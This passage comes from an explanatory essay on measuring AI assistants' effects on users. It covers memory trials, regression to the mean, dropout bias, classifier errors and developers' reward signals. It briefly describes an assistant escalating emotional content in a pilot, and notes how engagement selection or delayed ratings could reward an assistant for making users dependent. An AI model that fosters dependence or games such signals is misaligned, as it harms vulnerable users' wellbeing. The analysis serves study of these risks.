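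Comparison groups are just as important for judging the effects of stored memories. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with an assistant for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One group's assistant had no memory of earlier sessions, another's received summaries of them, and a third's received a profile based on a questionnaire. Changes in how close people felt to the assistant, and in how competent and useful they found it, came mainly from repeated use, not personalisation. Without the group whose assistant had no memory, the changes could easily have been attributed to memory.

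Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and what they shared about themselves, so a developer can't assume that stored memories are harmless. In a pilot, the model had also escalated the emotional content of conversations, so the researchers changed its instructions to prevent this. Their results therefore describe the corrected assistant, and they cover less than a week.

### Separating the assistant's effects from everything else

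A comparison group in a trial serves the same purpose as the inaction baseline in research on side effects. Studies that only observe users have no such baseline, and correlations in the trial data from OpenAI and MIT show how confusing their results can be. People who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT more (a correlation of −0.09 between socialising and use), and people who used it more tended to socialise less by the end (−0.22). Yet the least sociable people tended to improve slightly relative to the rest (−0.07), when one might have expected them to decline most.

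Phang and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may explain this. Suppose a woman's loneliness is usually 3.0 on the four-point scale, but she joins a study during a bad week and scores 3.4. A month later she is likely to score about 3.0 again, whatever the assistant said to her. A developer who used her first score as the baseline would record a drop of 0.4 and penalise, or credit, the assistant for a change it didn't cause.

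Long studies also lose participants, which can bias their results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, and found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. Only 439 completed the second survey, about a year later, and 108 of these no longer used chatbots. Suppose that, of 1,000 users, half gain a point of wellbeing and half lose one. If 50% of those who gained return for the second survey but only 25% of those who lost do, the results will show an average gain of 0.33 points when the true average change is zero. The study used a statistical correction for dropout, but such corrections depend on correctly modelling why people left.

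Even if everyone stays in the study, a user may have come to the assistant because she was already lonely. Her loneliness may then increase because a friend moved away, because the assistant replaced her friends, or both. It may also be unchanged, with the only difference being what she tells the assistant. In the rated Claude conversations, signs of vulnerability became much more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues could not tell whether users had become more vulnerable, had grown more comfortable talking about their troubles, or were different people from those who had given ratings before. If the woman with the household budget mentions her debts for the first time, a classifier may record her as newly vulnerable even though she has had the debts for years. This is a description-only change, and a penalty based on the classifier would punish the assistant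 because she felt able to confide in it.

The opposite error is also likely. A classifier whose only input is what she types can't detect a misdirected rent payment that she hasn't noticed. It also can't detect that she has stopped calling her friends unless she mentions it.

Classifiers also make mistakes about what people do say. One meant to detect users who treated Claude as their master also flagged users who had told Claude to call *them* master. In the ChatGPT trial, one flagged message was enough to flag the conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will flag about 5% of conversations with five messages but 63% of those with a hundred. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and ran an additional analysis to adjust for it. If the flags were used as a training signal, the bias would teach an assistant to keep conversations short.

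### What developers say they train for

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI listed some of the questions behind its reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for the model's behaviour, and whether users like them. It said it puts significant weight on people's welfare, but none of the listed signals measures a change in a user. In its first account, the company had promised to give much more weight to "long-term user satisfaction" and offer more personalisation. Long-term satisfaction, like other delayed ratings, could still reward an assistant for making someone dependent on it.

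Engagement can influence an assistant even if no reward signal includes it. OpenAI's A/B tests recorded usage patterns as well as ratings. A company that tests several versions of an assistant and launches the one people use most is selecting for engagement, much as best-of-32 sampling selects for a reward model's score, but from far fewer candidates.

None of these companies' accounts reports training a reward model on measured changes in users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues, whose lead author worked at Anthropic, propose, as future work, reward models that account for empowerment and long-term outcomes. They also say that developers now train assistants partly on artificial examples written to follow a set of principles, so a company could discourage disempowering replies without measuring users' states. Finding out whether this protects users would still require testing it on them.

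The size of these trials may explain why nobody has used such measurements as labels. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people in each group so that they could reliably detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between versions of an assistant. A trial of that size gives one average for each version, but a reward model needs a label for each of many thousands of pairs of replies. A developer could still run one such trial before a launch, to check whether an assistant trained with a change penalty leaves people better off than the same assistant trained without it.
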